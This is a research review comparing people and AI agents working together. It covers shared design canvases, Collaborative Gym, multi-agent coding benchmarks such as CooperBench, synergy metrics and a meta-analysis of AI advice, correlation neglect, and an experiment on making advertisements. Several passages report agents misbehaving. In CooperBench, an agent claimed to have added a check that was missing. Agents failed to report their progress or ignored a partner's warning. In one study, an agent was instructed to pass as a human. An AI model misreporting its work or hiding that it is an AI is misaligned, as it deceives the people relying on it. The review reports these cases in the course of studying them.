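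The decision model combines the triggers with the designers' explanations. Designers who don't yet know how well the agent can do a job watch it work, often to the end, and may let mistakes pass to learn what it can do. Designers who already know compare the importance of the agent's job with that of their own. If their own work matters much more, they leave the agent alone, then return to watching it as their own work nears completion.

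After a trigger, designers tended to edit directly if they had no other work and found it easier to show what they meant than to explain it. If they were busy and thought words would be enough, they gave an instruction. They stopped the agent if they didn't know how to help or thought it couldn't do the job. Some did nothing because correcting the agent seemed like too much trouble. Unless they had stopped the agent, they then went back to weighing its job against their own, so the division of work could change several times during one request.

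The researchers adjusted the model until it fitted all 255 turns, so it describes these 12 designers and still needs testing on others. They also didn't score the finished pages or compare CLEO with the earlier agent on the same tasks, so we don't know whether concurrent work produced better designs or how much edit tracking contributed.

Coding agents have similar trouble when a user edits the code during a task. In *SWE-Touch*, such edits lowered their scores by up to 16.5 percentage points. The edits caused the drop, not the messages that came with them.

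### Sharing the initiative

CLEO starts work only when the designer asks. In Collaborative Gym, the agent can also start something itself, so it needs to know when the situation has changed. A person can keep an eye on the screen, but a language model does nothing until a program calls it. Shao and colleagues therefore built a system that sends notifications for four kinds of event:

- When something shared changes, such as the document, both partners get a notification.
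- When something private changes, such as one partner's search results, only that partner gets one.
- When a partner sends a message, the recipient gets one.
- When nothing has happened for a set time, both get one.

Without the notification about inactivity, each partner could wait indefinitely for the other.

After a notification, the agent can act on the task, send a message or wait. Shao and colleagues found that letting an ordinary agent send messages wasn't enough to make it collaborate well. For example, when a GPT-4o agent analysed data with a simulated person, its average score on the tasks it finished was 0.31, compared with 0.41 when it worked alone.

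Adding a planning module that splits each choice into two steps raised the score to 0.43. The language model first reads the task description, messages, earlier actions and current state of the work, and decides only whether to act, send a message or do nothing. If it decides to act or send a message, it then works out exactly what to do or write.

The module also made the partners share the initiative more evenly. To measure this, the researchers used another language model to pick out the messages that directed the work or established a shared understanding. If $p_i$ is partner $i$'s share of these messages and there are $N$ partners, the *initiative entropy* is

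$$H_{\text{init}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i \log_N p_i.$$

For two partners, the score is 1 if they share the initiative evenly, 0.47 if they split it 90 to 10, and 0 if one partner never takes it. When the GPT-4o agent wrote about related research, planning raised the score from 0.16 to 0.79.

People don't always want an even split, since someone who knows the field may prefer to lead. But a low score can also mean that the person has to direct every step.

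### Teams compared with the agent alone

The researchers then tested the GPT-4o agent with planning in 150 sessions with 99 people who had relevant expertise or a practical need for the work. Users compared each team's result with what a fully autonomous agent had produced from the initial request.

| Task | Team's result preferred | 95% confidence interval | Satisfaction with the collaboration (1 to 5) |
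| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planning a trip | 86% | 76% to 96% | 3.78 |
| Analysing data | 74% | 62% to 86% | 4.06 |
| Writing about related research | 66% | 53% to 79% | 3.06 |

The person's knowledge probably explains much of the advantage. A traveller could tell their partner that they hate early flights, while the autonomous agent had only the original request. People may also favour a result they helped to produce. Since nobody did the tasks without an agent, the win rates can't show augmentation or synergy.

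All 150 sessions produced a finished result. In the earlier tests with simulated people, many teams ran out of steps, and the researchers scored quality only for the work that teams delivered, which can make teams look better than they are. When planning trips alone, the GPT-4o agent delivered 87 per cent of the plans, with an average score of 0.59. With a simulated person, it delivered 74 per cent, with an average score of 0.67. If each missing plan counts as zero, the averages fall to 0.52 alone and 0.49 with the simulated person, so the team no longer scores higher. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the team still scores higher, by 0.64 to 0.57.

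Shao and colleagues also compared the system with a version that made the partners take turns and locked the person's controls during the agent's turn. Professional travel planners and data analysts, 20 of each, tried both versions, and 70 per cent preferred the one without turns. In travel planning, satisfaction was 3.95 without turns and 3.55 with them, though the quality of the plans hardly differed (0.84 and 0.81).

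Partners can still fail to keep each other informed when they don't have to take turns. The researchers found communication failures, such as an agent working without reporting its progress, in 65 per cent of the sessions with real people. The agent lost track of the situation in 40 per cent of those sessions (80 per cent according to the conference abstract), for instance by asking a question the person had already answered.

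### Predicting when a person will step in

An agent that asks for confirmation at every step is tiresome, but one that never asks may take many steps in the wrong direction. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict when a person is about to intervene. They recorded 20 people each doing 20 web tasks with an agent, ten that were the same for everyone and ten that each person chose. On the shared tasks, the agent took an average of 7.1 steps and the person 1.6.

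People intervened to correct mistakes, get past obstacles such as captchas, and add preferences they hadn't mentioned. For example, someone buying toothpaste might not think to name a brand until the agent chooses one they don't want.

The researchers grouped people by how often, how much and how late they intervened, and by their *handback rate*, the share of interventions after which the agent resumed work. "Hands-off" users rarely intervened. "Takeover" users stepped in late and usually finished the task themselves. "Hands-on" users intervened often and alternated with the agent. "Collaborative" users made short, early interventions and then handed back control. An agent that waits to resume after a correction would suit collaborative users but might get in the way of takeover users.

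The prediction model receives the current web page, the previous steps and the agent's proposed next action, and decides whether the agent should continue or ask. Interventions were rare, so an agent that never asked would have been right at 85.3 per cent of the test steps. The best trained model, a version of Gemma 27B, had the same accuracy but predicted some of the interventions. Its F1 score for predicting interventions was 0.30, where 1 would mean it predicted every one with no false alarms. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.29 without special training, but the test included only about 37 interventions, so the difference between the two scores means little.

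The paper's abstract reports a 61.4 to 63.4 per cent improvement in prediction. This is the gain in accuracy over the same models before training, when they were wrong most of the time, so it is much less impressive than it sounds.

Guo and colleagues also built a browser agent, PlowPilot, that asks for help only when the model predicts that the user will intervene. Sixteen people rated it 36.8 per cent higher on average than participants had rated the earlier agent. But only four people had used both, and the comparison measured opinions rather than results. Even a perfect model of this kind would predict when people intervene, which may not be when they should. If someone trusts the agent too much, it would learn not to ask them for help when a check would be most useful.

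### When more partners make the result worse

*Process loss* is the performance a team loses to the effort and errors of coordinating. In *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration*, Kotalwar, Das and Rosé (2026) measured it across 1,482 simulated sessions in Collaborative Gym. The teams answered 38 archaeology questions from tables of data. Each team had one agent and up to two simulated people. One simulated person had instructions to focus on data analysis, and the other on the meaning of the question and the evidence. The same language model, DeepSeek V3.2, played all the roles.

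| Team | Ordinary shared workspace | With shared memory and approval gates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent alone | 0.71 | not tested |
| Agent and data analyst | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Agent and researcher | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Agent and both | 0.63 | 0.76 |

In the ordinary workspace, teams could have the right expertise and still ignore it. In one case, a team had to determine when copper first peaked. The simulated data analyst asked for broader evidence, but nothing made the agent wait for it. The agent used its own method and answered the 9th century BCE. The correct answer was the 35th century BCE.

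Before starting, the team writes a *shared memory*, a record of who knows what, who will do which part and what evidence the answer needs. The team also chooses which actions need approval and from whom. An *approval gate* blocks each of these actions until the chosen partner accepts it. With these additions, the simulated analyst checked the method for the copper question before the agent wrote its answer.

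Neither addition worked as well alone in the three-member teams. They scored 0.69 with only shared memory and 0.64 with only gates, which the researchers had assigned in advance. Memory helps a team decide who should check what, but only a gate makes the others wait for the check. Using both required about 18 messages per session instead of six.

The evidence for process loss is stronger than the evidence that structured teams beat the agent alone. The structured teams scored 0.76 and the agent 0.71, but the standard errors are about 0.05 or 0.06, so that lead could easily be chance. On a separate measure of how well the evidence supported the answer, the three-member teams scored 0.19 without the additions and 0.23 with them, both below the 0.28 the agent scored alone.

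Approval gates also depend on the approver checking the work. *TeamBench* (2026) includes 40 sessions with human participants, and those who worked with agents often fell into approving quickly. A gate wouldn't have helped with the copper question if the analyst had accepted the agent's method without looking at it.

### Two agents working on one program

Programming is a stricter test of divided work because software can check whether the combined result runs. In *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), two agents each add a feature to the same program. They work on separate copies and can learn about each other's changes only through messages. A script then merges the two versions and runs the tests for both features. For comparison, one agent adds both features alone.

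The researchers designed the benchmark's 652 tasks so that the features were compatible but likely to affect the same code. Pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded in about 25 per cent of the tasks, roughly half the rate of one agent with the same workload. In a test with 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6 per cent with two agents to 46.5 per cent with three and 30.0 per cent with four.

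The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages, which made merge conflicts less common but didn't improve the success rate. Conflicts occurred in 29.4 per cent of cases when an agent began by sending a plan, and in 51.5 per cent when none did. But two agents can agree on who edits which lines and still write code that doesn't fit together. In one case, they agreed on the lines but never discussed what values their code should use.

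The researchers read through 50 failed attempts and put the causes into three groups:

- **Expectation (42 per cent).** An agent knew what its partner was doing but worked as if that code wouldn't exist.
- **Commitment (32 per cent).** An agent didn't do what it had promised. One reported that it had added a check to the code, but the check was missing after the merge.
- **Communication (26 per cent).** The agents failed to exchange the information they needed. One asked which approach its partner preferred, got no answer and carried on.

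Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) describes an exchange in which an agent warned its partner that adding both their parts to its copy would cause a conflict. The partner repeated the details of the warning but did not act on it, replying that it would add the complete section, including the other agent's part.

Splitting the work doesn't have to cause this much trouble. In the later conference version, Khatua and colleagues report that pairs of human developers solved nine out of ten tasks under the same restrictions, while agents solved three out of ten. Even when each agent could add its own feature alone, pairs of the best models failed about half the time.

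The gap has narrowed with newer models and better organisation. In May 2026, CooperBench (2026) published these results for GPT-5.5:

| Arrangement | Success rate | Median time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One agent | 56% | 3 min 50 s |
| Two equal agents that could exchange code | 51% | 3 min 26 s |
| A lead and a member, with a shared task list and notes | 61% | 4 min 23 s |

In 32 per cent of the pairs of equals, both agents ended up with identical code, which could happen when they copied from each other and lost one of the features. In the other arrangement, after the member had finished, the lead took about two minutes to combine both features before submitting them. In a smaller test, removing the task list reduced successes from 31 out of 50 to 20 out of 48, and removing the shared notes reduced them to 15 out of 46.

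Stronger models may also cope better with larger teams. In *CoCoBench* (2026), which tests planning for simulated robots and similar agents, the average success rate fell from 48.8 per cent with two agents to 43.1 per cent with four, but the rates for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 stayed fairly steady.

In *Relic*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents turn repeated problems into team rules, such as requiring a partner to review any change to shared code. Their pairs solved 79.1 per cent of the CooperBench tasks that remained after the researchers excluded 183 as broken. On 47 tasks using the same model, pairs solved 28 and a single agent solved 26. This difference is too small to show that pairs are better, but they no longer did worse than a single agent.

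Du and colleagues also tested whether rules help agents that are new to a team. The agents' code behaved correctly in 25.4 per cent of tests without the rules, 34.6 per cent when the agents could read the rules, and 41.2 per cent when software also enforced them. As with the approval gates, agreements seem to work better when they are enforced.

Another way to avoid clashes is to plan the division before anyone starts. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) gives agents separate parts of the code and merges a change before any work that depends on it. This requires an accurate description of each part and agents that keep to it. Planning ahead would have been hard with Son and colleagues' designers, who often worked out what they wanted by watching the page develop.

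### What simulated people and agent pairs can stand in for

Simulated people reproduce some of the problems that real people have with agents. Shao and colleagues sorted the failures in Collaborative Gym into 26 types and found that the types ranked similarly by frequency with real and simulated people (rank correlation 0.80). Simulations are therefore useful for finding likely problems before a study with real people.

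Simulated teams are less reliable for predicting whether a real team will finish, since only the simulated teams left tasks undelivered. Shao and colleagues attribute this difference to the real participants' persistence, though the simulated teams were also limited to 30 steps.

Kotalwar and colleagues' simulation probably underestimates what a second person can contribute. The simulated researcher had extra instructions but used the same model as the agent, so it brought little knowledge that the agent lacked. A real archaeologist might know something that changes the answer. The simulated people also saw only their own past actions, while the agent saw everyone's, so they would find it harder to notice a change and step in.

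Khatua and colleagues suggest that working with people and working with agents rely on the same basic abilities, but they didn't test mixed pairs. In CooperBench, paired coding agents can't see each other's work, whereas a designer using CLEO can see a mistake on the canvas and correct it immediately. Tests of paired agents also can't show whether a person will stop intervening after an agent undoes their edits, or will approve the agent's work without checking.

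The benchmarks also can't show how common clashes are in ordinary work. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) says this of its own tasks, which the researchers chose because they require coordination. It adds that tests can show whether combined code works, but collaborative writing and open-ended research have no equally reliable check.

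## How team advantage is measured, and what studies of AI advice found

The coding benchmarks compare a pair of agents with one agent that has the same workload. When a person is on the team, a fair comparison needs at least three scores: the person's alone ($H$), the AI's alone ($A$) and the team's ($T$). The team shows *augmentation* if it does better than the person alone, and synergy if it also does better than the AI alone:

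$$\text{augmentation: } T > H, \qquad \text{synergy: } T > \max(H, A).$$

Suppose a person answers 70 per cent of a set of questions correctly, an AI answers 80 per cent correctly, and the two together answer 77 per cent correctly. The team shows augmentation because it does better than the person alone, but it doesn't show synergy because it does worse than the AI alone.

There can be good reasons to keep the person anyway. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, point out that legal, ethical or safety reasons may rule out full automation, in which case augmentation is the more useful measure. A person may also prevent a few very serious errors that hardly affect the average. Without such a reason, it is hard to justify a team that performs worse than the AI alone. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* notes that augmentation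 is easy to achieve when the AI is more accurate than the person, because the person only has to accept all its recommendations.

### Ratios and standardised differences

The simplest measure of synergy divides the team's average score by the better member's:

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{T}{\max(H, A)}.$$

In the example, this ratio is 77/80, or 0.96. *A Test for Evaluating Performance in Human-Computer Systems* (2022) proposes such ratios for comparing teams with people alone, computers alone or other baselines.

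A ratio is easy to read, but *A Test for Evaluating Performance in Human-AI Systems* explains that it needs a scale with a true zero, such as the number of soups. Accuracy on yes-or-no questions is less suitable, because someone who knows nothing will still get about half of them right. If only the points above 50 count, the team's ratio to the AI drops from 77/80, or 0.96, to 27/30, or 0.90. Measured by mistakes, the same result is 23 by the team for every 20 by the AI, or 15 per cent more.

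To combine many experiments, researchers often use *Hedges' g*, which expresses the difference relative to how much individual scores vary:

$$g = J \cdot \frac{\bar{T} - \bar{B}}{s}.$$

Here $\bar{T}$ is the team's average score and $\bar{B}$ is the baseline's average score. The baseline is the person alone for augmentation, and the better of the person alone and the AI alone for synergy. $s$ is the typical spread of the scores, and $J$ is a correction for small samples (about 0.98 for two groups of 20). By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

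If individual scores in the example typically vary by 10 points, Hedges' $g$ is about +0.7 for augmentation and −0.3 for synergy. If they vary by only 5 points, the same results give +1.4 and −0.6. Researchers can use $g$ to pool experiments that measure accuracy, time or quality, but it partly reflects how alike the participants were and doesn't show whether a difference matters in practice.

The baseline for synergy is also slightly unfair to teams. Even if a person and an AI are equally good, one will usually score higher by chance, and the team is compared with that higher score. In small experiments, this makes teams look a little worse than they are.

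### One partner or two

The choice of baseline can reverse a verdict. Suppose these are the average scores in a kitchen where either cook can make soup alone (the numbers are invented):

| Who cooks | Soups per game | Mixed team's score divided by this |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One person | 5 | 2.00 |
| One agent | 7 | 1.43 |
| Two people | 9 | 1.11 |
| Two agents | 13 | 0.77 |
| A person and an agent | 10 | 1.00 |

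The mixed team makes more soup than either cook alone, so it shows synergy. But any second cook adds labor, and two agents would make three more soups than the mixed team. If a person is already in the kitchen and there is room for one more cook, the fair comparison is with two people, and the agent is the better choice. The mixed team should be compared with two agents if nobody has to be there, and by that comparison the person lowers the team's output.

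The Overcooked speed experiment allowed for this by comparing mixed teams with same-kind pairs.

Most studies of AI advice have a similar problem, because they compare a person who gets the advice only with a person who works alone. A doctor who consults an AI has two opinions to work with, so this comparison doesn't show whether the AI gives better advice than a colleague would.

### When errors overlap

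How much a team could gain depends on whether its members make the same mistakes. The table shows two possibilities for the person who is right 70 per cent of the time and the AI that is right 80 per cent of the time, when both answer yes-or-no questions.

| Who is right | Their errors are independent | The AI errs only where the person also errs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both | 56% | 70% |
| Only the person | 14% | 0% |
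| Only the AI | 24% | 10% |
| Neither | 6% | 20% |
| **Accuracy if the team always picks the right one** | **94%** | **80%** |

Suppose a person is right in 70 per cent of cases and an AI in 80 per cent. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.3 × 0.2, or 6 per cent, of cases, so a team that always chose the correct answer when either member had it would reach 94 per cent. If the AI errs only where the person also errs, the person can never correct the AI, and the team can do no better than the AI's 80 per cent.

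Real teams don't know in advance which member is right. With independent errors, the two disagree in 38 per cent of cases. If the team settles a share $q$ of those disagreements correctly, its accuracy is

$$0.56 + 0.38q.$$

Settling the disagreements by coin toss would give 75 per cent accuracy, which is worse than the AI alone. Always siding with the AI gives 80 per cent, because the AI is right in 63 per cent of the disagreements. To achieve synergy, the person has to settle more than 63 per cent of them correctly. Settling three quarters correctly would give 84.5 per cent, still far below 94.

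When the AI errs only where the person does, overruling it always makes the team worse. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) describes a more general result by Donahue and colleagues. In their model, a team can't outperform both members if one is at least as good as the other on every kind of case. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) derives limits on what combining judgments can achieve, and these limits apply equally to pairs of people.

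Confidence can help a team decide which member to trust if each member is usually more confident when right than when wrong. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* lists this as one condition for a team to outperform both its members. If the person is equally sure of every answer, the team cannot identify the 14 per cent of cases in which only the person is right.

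### What 106 experiments found

Vaccaro and colleagues looked for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured the person alone, the AI alone and the team. They found 106 experiments in 74 papers, with 370 effect sizes. On average, teams did better than the person alone but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone.

| Experiments | Effects | Augmentation ($g$) | Synergy ($g$) | 95% interval for synergy |
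| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 370 | +0.64 | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Person better alone | 121 | +0.40 | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI better alone | 249 | +0.74 | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Deciding | 336 | +0.65 | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating | 34 | +0.52 | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

When the AI is better alone, making it stronger favors augmentation because the person gets more help, but it makes synergy harder because the team has a higher score to beat. The AI was better alone in two thirds of the effects, so the overall effect of −0.23 depends heavily on the tasks that researchers chose. If the person had been better in half of them, the overall effect would have been close to zero, based on a simple average of +0.46 and −0.54.

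In one of these experiments, people classified several kinds of material using the same interface, and the AI was equally accurate on each kind. The last column is calculated rather than observed. It shows the accuracy a team could reach if its members' errors were independent and it always followed whichever member was right.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together | Best possible with independent errors |
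| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | 88% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | 95% |

On their own, people were hardly better than chance at spotting fake reviews. The AI's help raised their accuracy by 14 percentage points, but they would have done even better by accepting its answer every time. In the bird task, people were better than the AI on their own, and its help raised their accuracy by nine points, which was most of the possible improvement.

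Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Some later evidence fits this. Zewe (2026) reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that non-experts diagnosing skin cancer deferred to the AI even when it was wrong, while clinicians were more likely to catch its errors.

A simpler explanation for part of the pattern may be that people often keep their first answer, which matters because a person made the final decision in more than 95 per cent of the systems. Keeping it does little harm if the person is the better judge, but a lot if the AI is. This can't explain the result for the bird task, where people must have recognised many of the cases in which the AI was right and they were wrong.

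The difference between decision and creation tasks was statistically significant, but it is still uncertain because the interval for creation tasks includes zero and only 34 effects came from them. Vaccaro and colleagues think creative work gives both partners more room to contribute. For example, a person can supply the idea for a picture or document, and the AI can fill in the routine parts. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and then the person chose between the two answers.

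Only three experiments divided the work into separate parts beforehand. They gave an average synergy of +0.22, but the interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87. These were the results:

- **Rehabilitation.** Therapists told an AI which features of a patient's movement mattered, and the AI made the assessment. Together they were right 93 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for the therapists and 87 per cent for the AI.
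- **Image classification.** An AI estimated whether it or a person would do better on each image, and passed on the ones it expected the person to get right. Accuracy was 84 per cent, compared with 67 per cent for people and 75 per cent for the AI.
- **Summaries.** An AI drafted summaries and people edited them. The results scored 5.5 out of 7, compared with 4.7 for the AI's drafts and 5.8 for summaries that people wrote without it.

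The first two suggest that the person doesn't always need to make the final decision. The third shows that dividing the work doesn't help if the weaker partner does the part that matters most.

### The same comparison with generative AI

Most of the systems in those experiments were older kinds of AI that classify or predict. Synergy seemed to improve from −0.56 in 2020 to +0.11 in the first half of 2023, though the last figure is uncertain enough that the true value could be negative.

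The same three researchers have since repeated the analysis for generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) describes a system in which AI agents search for new studies, read them and extract the results. By 26 October 2026, it had collected 1,955 effects from 420 papers, nearly all of them new. Average augmentation was +0.53. Average synergy was −0.35 (interval −0.52 to −0.18). Without eight unusual experiments, average synergy was −0.20.

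So more capable AI hasn't yet removed the loss. It may even add to the loss, because a stronger AI is harder for a team to beat. But only 171 of the 1,955 effects came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. The other 91 per cent can show that people do better with AI than without it, but not whether the team does better than the AI alone.

Synergy was higher when the partners divided the work, for instance by doing different subtasks. This finding now rests on more than three experiments, but it still comes from comparing studies that differ in many other ways. The AI agents may also have misread some papers. The researchers and a second AI from another developer each checked samples of 30 papers at every stage. The second AI agreed with 83 per cent of the decisions about which full papers to include, and disagreed only over papers it couldn't open.

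### Explanations without feedback

In the 2024 analysis, neither explaining the AI's advice nor showing how confident the AI was made a significant difference to synergy. An explanation is meant to help a person decide when to trust an AI. For example, if an AI flags a hotel review as fake because it contains no details about the room, the person can judge whether that is a good reason.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, think people rarely had a chance to learn from the explanations. They went back to the same 74 papers and recorded how each experiment worked. A typical participant came for one session, got no practice, worked through about 30 cases and never found out which of their answers were right. Someone who believed that genuine reviews always describe the room could therefore go on believing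 it to the end.

Only 10 of the 74 studies gave participants *outcome feedback*, the right answer after each case. Berger and colleagues compared the effects with and without it.

| Experiments | Effects | Average synergy ($g$) | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feedback | 98 | +0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Explanations and feedback | 24 | +0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
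| Explanations but no feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

Explanations without feedback were associated with a clear loss. Explanations with feedback were associated with an average gain, but the interval includes a small loss. The estimated difference between the two was 0.60, with an interval from 0 to 0.94. When the AI gave no explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

This is a plausible account of why explanations have helped less than expected, but it can't show that feedback causes synergy, because none of the studies gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others. The few studies that gave feedback may have used easier tasks, or tasks in which the AI's mistakes followed a pattern people could spot. Berger and colleagues repeated the analysis 12 times, each time controlling for one other feature of the experiments, and the direction of the results stayed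 the same. They still call the findings correlational and ask for experiments that vary feedback directly.

Averages over a whole session could also hide some learning, because they combine the first cases with the last. In three studies with data on individual cases, participants increasingly sided with a better AI, but only if they had useful information to learn from.

Feedback is harder to provide at work than in an experiment. A radiologist may not find out for months whether a diagnosis was right, or may never find out. The kitchen game gives feedback within seconds, because everyone can see whether a soup reached the counter. But it doesn't show which cook's decision caused a delay.

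### Hearing the same evidence twice

Even someone who knows how accurate an AI is can misuse its advice by overlooking what the advice is based on. Suppose a doctor thinks a fracture is 50% likely before she examines a patient. The patient's account of the accident is evidence for a fracture, but the X-ray is evidence against one. She can combine independent pieces of evidence by expressing each in log-odds, positive for a fracture and negative against, and adding them up.

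Suppose the patient's account contributes +3 to the log-odds of a fracture and the X-ray contributes −2. The total is +1, so the probability of a fracture is 73 per cent. An AI that has seen only the X-ray then also reports −2, which adds no new information. If the doctor treats this report as a second opinion, she counts the X-ray twice, and it outweighs the patient's account. Her total becomes 3 − 2 − 2 = −1, and her estimate falls to 27 per cent.

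Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, call this mistake *correlation neglect*. Their mathematical model, from a team based mainly at MIT, shows when it makes a person less accurate than they would be alone. In the model, a person who neglects the overlap completely decides according to the sign of

$$\ell_H + \hat{\beta}\,\ell_A,$$

where $\ell_H$ is the person's own evidence in log-odds, $\ell_A$ is the AI's, and $\hat{\beta}$ is the weight the person gives it. A weight of 1 means full trust. The overlap, $\lambda$, is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. Advice can do harm only if

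$$\lambda > 1 - \frac{\hat{\beta}}{2}.$$

With full trust, this means an overlap of more than half. The AI also has to be weak enough that its new information doesn't make up for the double counting.

Take a person who is right 76 per cent of the time, trusts the AI fully and already has 90 per cent of its evidence. The model's formulas then give three ranges:

- If the AI alone is right less than about 74 per cent of the time, the person does better without it.
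- Between about 74 and 77 per cent, the team does better than either.
- Above about 77 per cent, the AI does better alone.

When the AI's accuracy is low, improving it can make the team worse. If the AI's accuracy rises from 50 to 65 per cent, the team's accuracy drops from 76 to about 75 per cent, because the AI repeats more evidence and adds very little. This is the largest loss in the example. In this model, double counting reduces accuracy only slightly and mainly narrows the range in which a team is worthwhile.

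Some distrust can protect against double counting. A person who gives the AI half weight is safe until the overlap exceeds 75 per cent. But this person also makes less use of the new information a strong AI provides, so the AI overtakes the team sooner.

Kong and colleagues then applied the model to 2,199 answers from 315 people in an existing experiment, ChatBench. Participants answered multiple-choice questions about mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with an AI. Their accuracy rose from 61 per cent alone to 82 per cent with the AI.

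| AI | AI alone | Team | Estimated overlap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 88.4% | 85.1% | 7% |
| Llama-3.1-8b | 78.7% | 79.5% | 13% |

The main problem in this experiment was distrust, because people gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. The experiment found no evidence that double counting harmed people. The data are inconsistent with people ignoring the overlap completely, and there was very little overlap to ignore. At the weight people gave the AI's evidence, the model predicts harm only if the overlap exceeds about 86 per cent. Correlation neglect is a well-described risk, but the overlap here was far below that level. Correlation neglect may matter more when a person and an AI have read the same file, as a doctor and a diagnostic program often have.

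*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) similarly divides the value of advice into the new information the AI provides and a penalty for how the person misuses it. In ChatBench, reducing the penalty would have helped only with the stronger AI, GPT-4o. When Kong and colleagues simulated people who settled disagreements with the AI according to their own confidence and the AI's record on each question, accuracy rose by 2.6 percentage points with GPT-4o but fell by 1.4 with Llama. The researchers think accuracy fell with Llama because the real participants could read the AI's reasoning and reject bad answers, while the simulated rule used only confidence and the AI's record.

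### From advice to action

Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026) make the most general attempt to turn such findings into guidance, in *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*. They use *complementarity* for what others call synergy, and base their framework on reasoning, memory and attention, which any team has to combine. They recommend that designers define goals and limits, divide the roles, guide what the partners pay attention to and question, build shared stores of knowledge, and keep training and evaluating the team.

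Dividing the roles fits the evidence on divided work, and continued training fits the evidence on feedback. But too little of either body of evidence comes from experiments to show that a team designed this way would achieve synergy. The framework also concerns decisions, and making a decision with an AI's advice is a narrow kind of teamwork.

Researchers use the word "team" both for one person working with one AI and for groups of people. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Team Label, Different Evidence*, read 86 papers on human-AI teaming and related work in full. Of the 27 that studied one person with one AI, 14 used words such as "team" or "collaboration", as did 20 of the 23 about groups of people working as peers. A study of a doctor reviewing endoscopy videos with an AI's suggestions and a study of an intensive-care team coordinating with an AI agent can therefore have the same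 label, though only the second shows how several people coordinate.

Most AI advice involves little coordination, judged by the three questions about forecast, initiative and revision. The AI offers an answer, the person accepts or rejects it, and the next case begins. A bad suggestion does little harm if the person ignores it, but when an agent acts, its mistake changes the task itself. If one cook puts the last free plate in the wrong place, the other has something to fix, whether or not they trusted each other.

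The average of −0.35 could therefore be too low or too high for agents that share the work. These agents can save time by doing one part while the person does another, which advice can't do. They can also get in the way, undo the person's changes or leave both partners waiting, and these losses don't appear in studies where the AI only recommends an answer.

Some shared tasks don't fit the measures. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 analysis excluded work that one of the partners can't do alone, because it needed a solo score for each partner. In Forced Coordination, either cook would score zero alone, so the ratio is undefined. Delivering a single soup would count as synergy, even if the two cooks worked together badly.

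## When people and agents that share the work do better than either alone

A full test of agents that share the work would compare four conditions on the same task: a person alone, two people, an agent alone, and a person with an agent. Most studies leave out the person alone, the agent alone, or both, so they can't show that the two do better together than either does alone.

### Making advertisements with a person or an agent

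In *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2026), Ju and Aral randomly assigned 976 people to work with another person and 1,258 to work with an agent that ran on GPT-4o, and nobody worked alone. In the experiment, run in October 2024, each pair had 40 minutes to make advertisements for a think tank's annual report. The partners shared a chat window and a canvas where both could edit the text, choose a stock photo or generate a new picture.

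Every ten seconds, a program prompted the agent to edit something, send a message or wait. The agent could do everything its partner could except submit an advertisement. It was instructed to pass as a person and to consult its partner before acting, so it had less freedom to act on its own than the shared canvas might suggest.

The 2,234 participants made 11,024 advertisements. Those who worked with an agent each made 50 per cent more than those who worked with another person, but human pairs still made more in total than pairs of one person and one agent.

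| | Human pairs | Mixed pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advertisements per person | 3.9 | 5.8 |
| Advertisements per team | 7.6 | 5.8 |

An employer could expect two people to make 7.6 advertisements if they worked together and 11.6 in total if each worked with an agent. But two people working separately without agents might also have made more than 7.6. Both members of a human pair had to confirm each submission, while a person working with an agent could submit without the agent's confirmation. Some of the gain may therefore come from removing a human partner rather than from adding an agent.

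About 1,200 other people rated the advertisements on seven-point scales. Text from mixed pairs scored 0.33 points higher, and their images scored 0.13 points lower. Raters said they were equally likely to click on either kind of advertisement. They judged the text on whether it was "present" as well as clear and engaging. Mixed pairs filled in the headline and other text fields 15 to 17 percentage points more often, so part of their higher text score may come from leaving fewer blanks.

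Mixed pairs also wrote advertisements whose text was more alike. Ju and Aral converted each advertisement's wording into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measured how far each list was from its group's average. The distance was about a third smaller for mixed pairs.

The researchers then ran about 2,000 of the advertisements on the social network X, where the ads got 4.9 million impressions and 7,546 clicks. The two kinds performed about equally well in clicks, cost per click and the time people spent reading the report. Ju and Aral attribute this to better text offsetting worse images. An extra point for text quality was associated with a click rate 0.007 percentage points higher, and an extra point for image quality lowered the cost per click by 29 cents.

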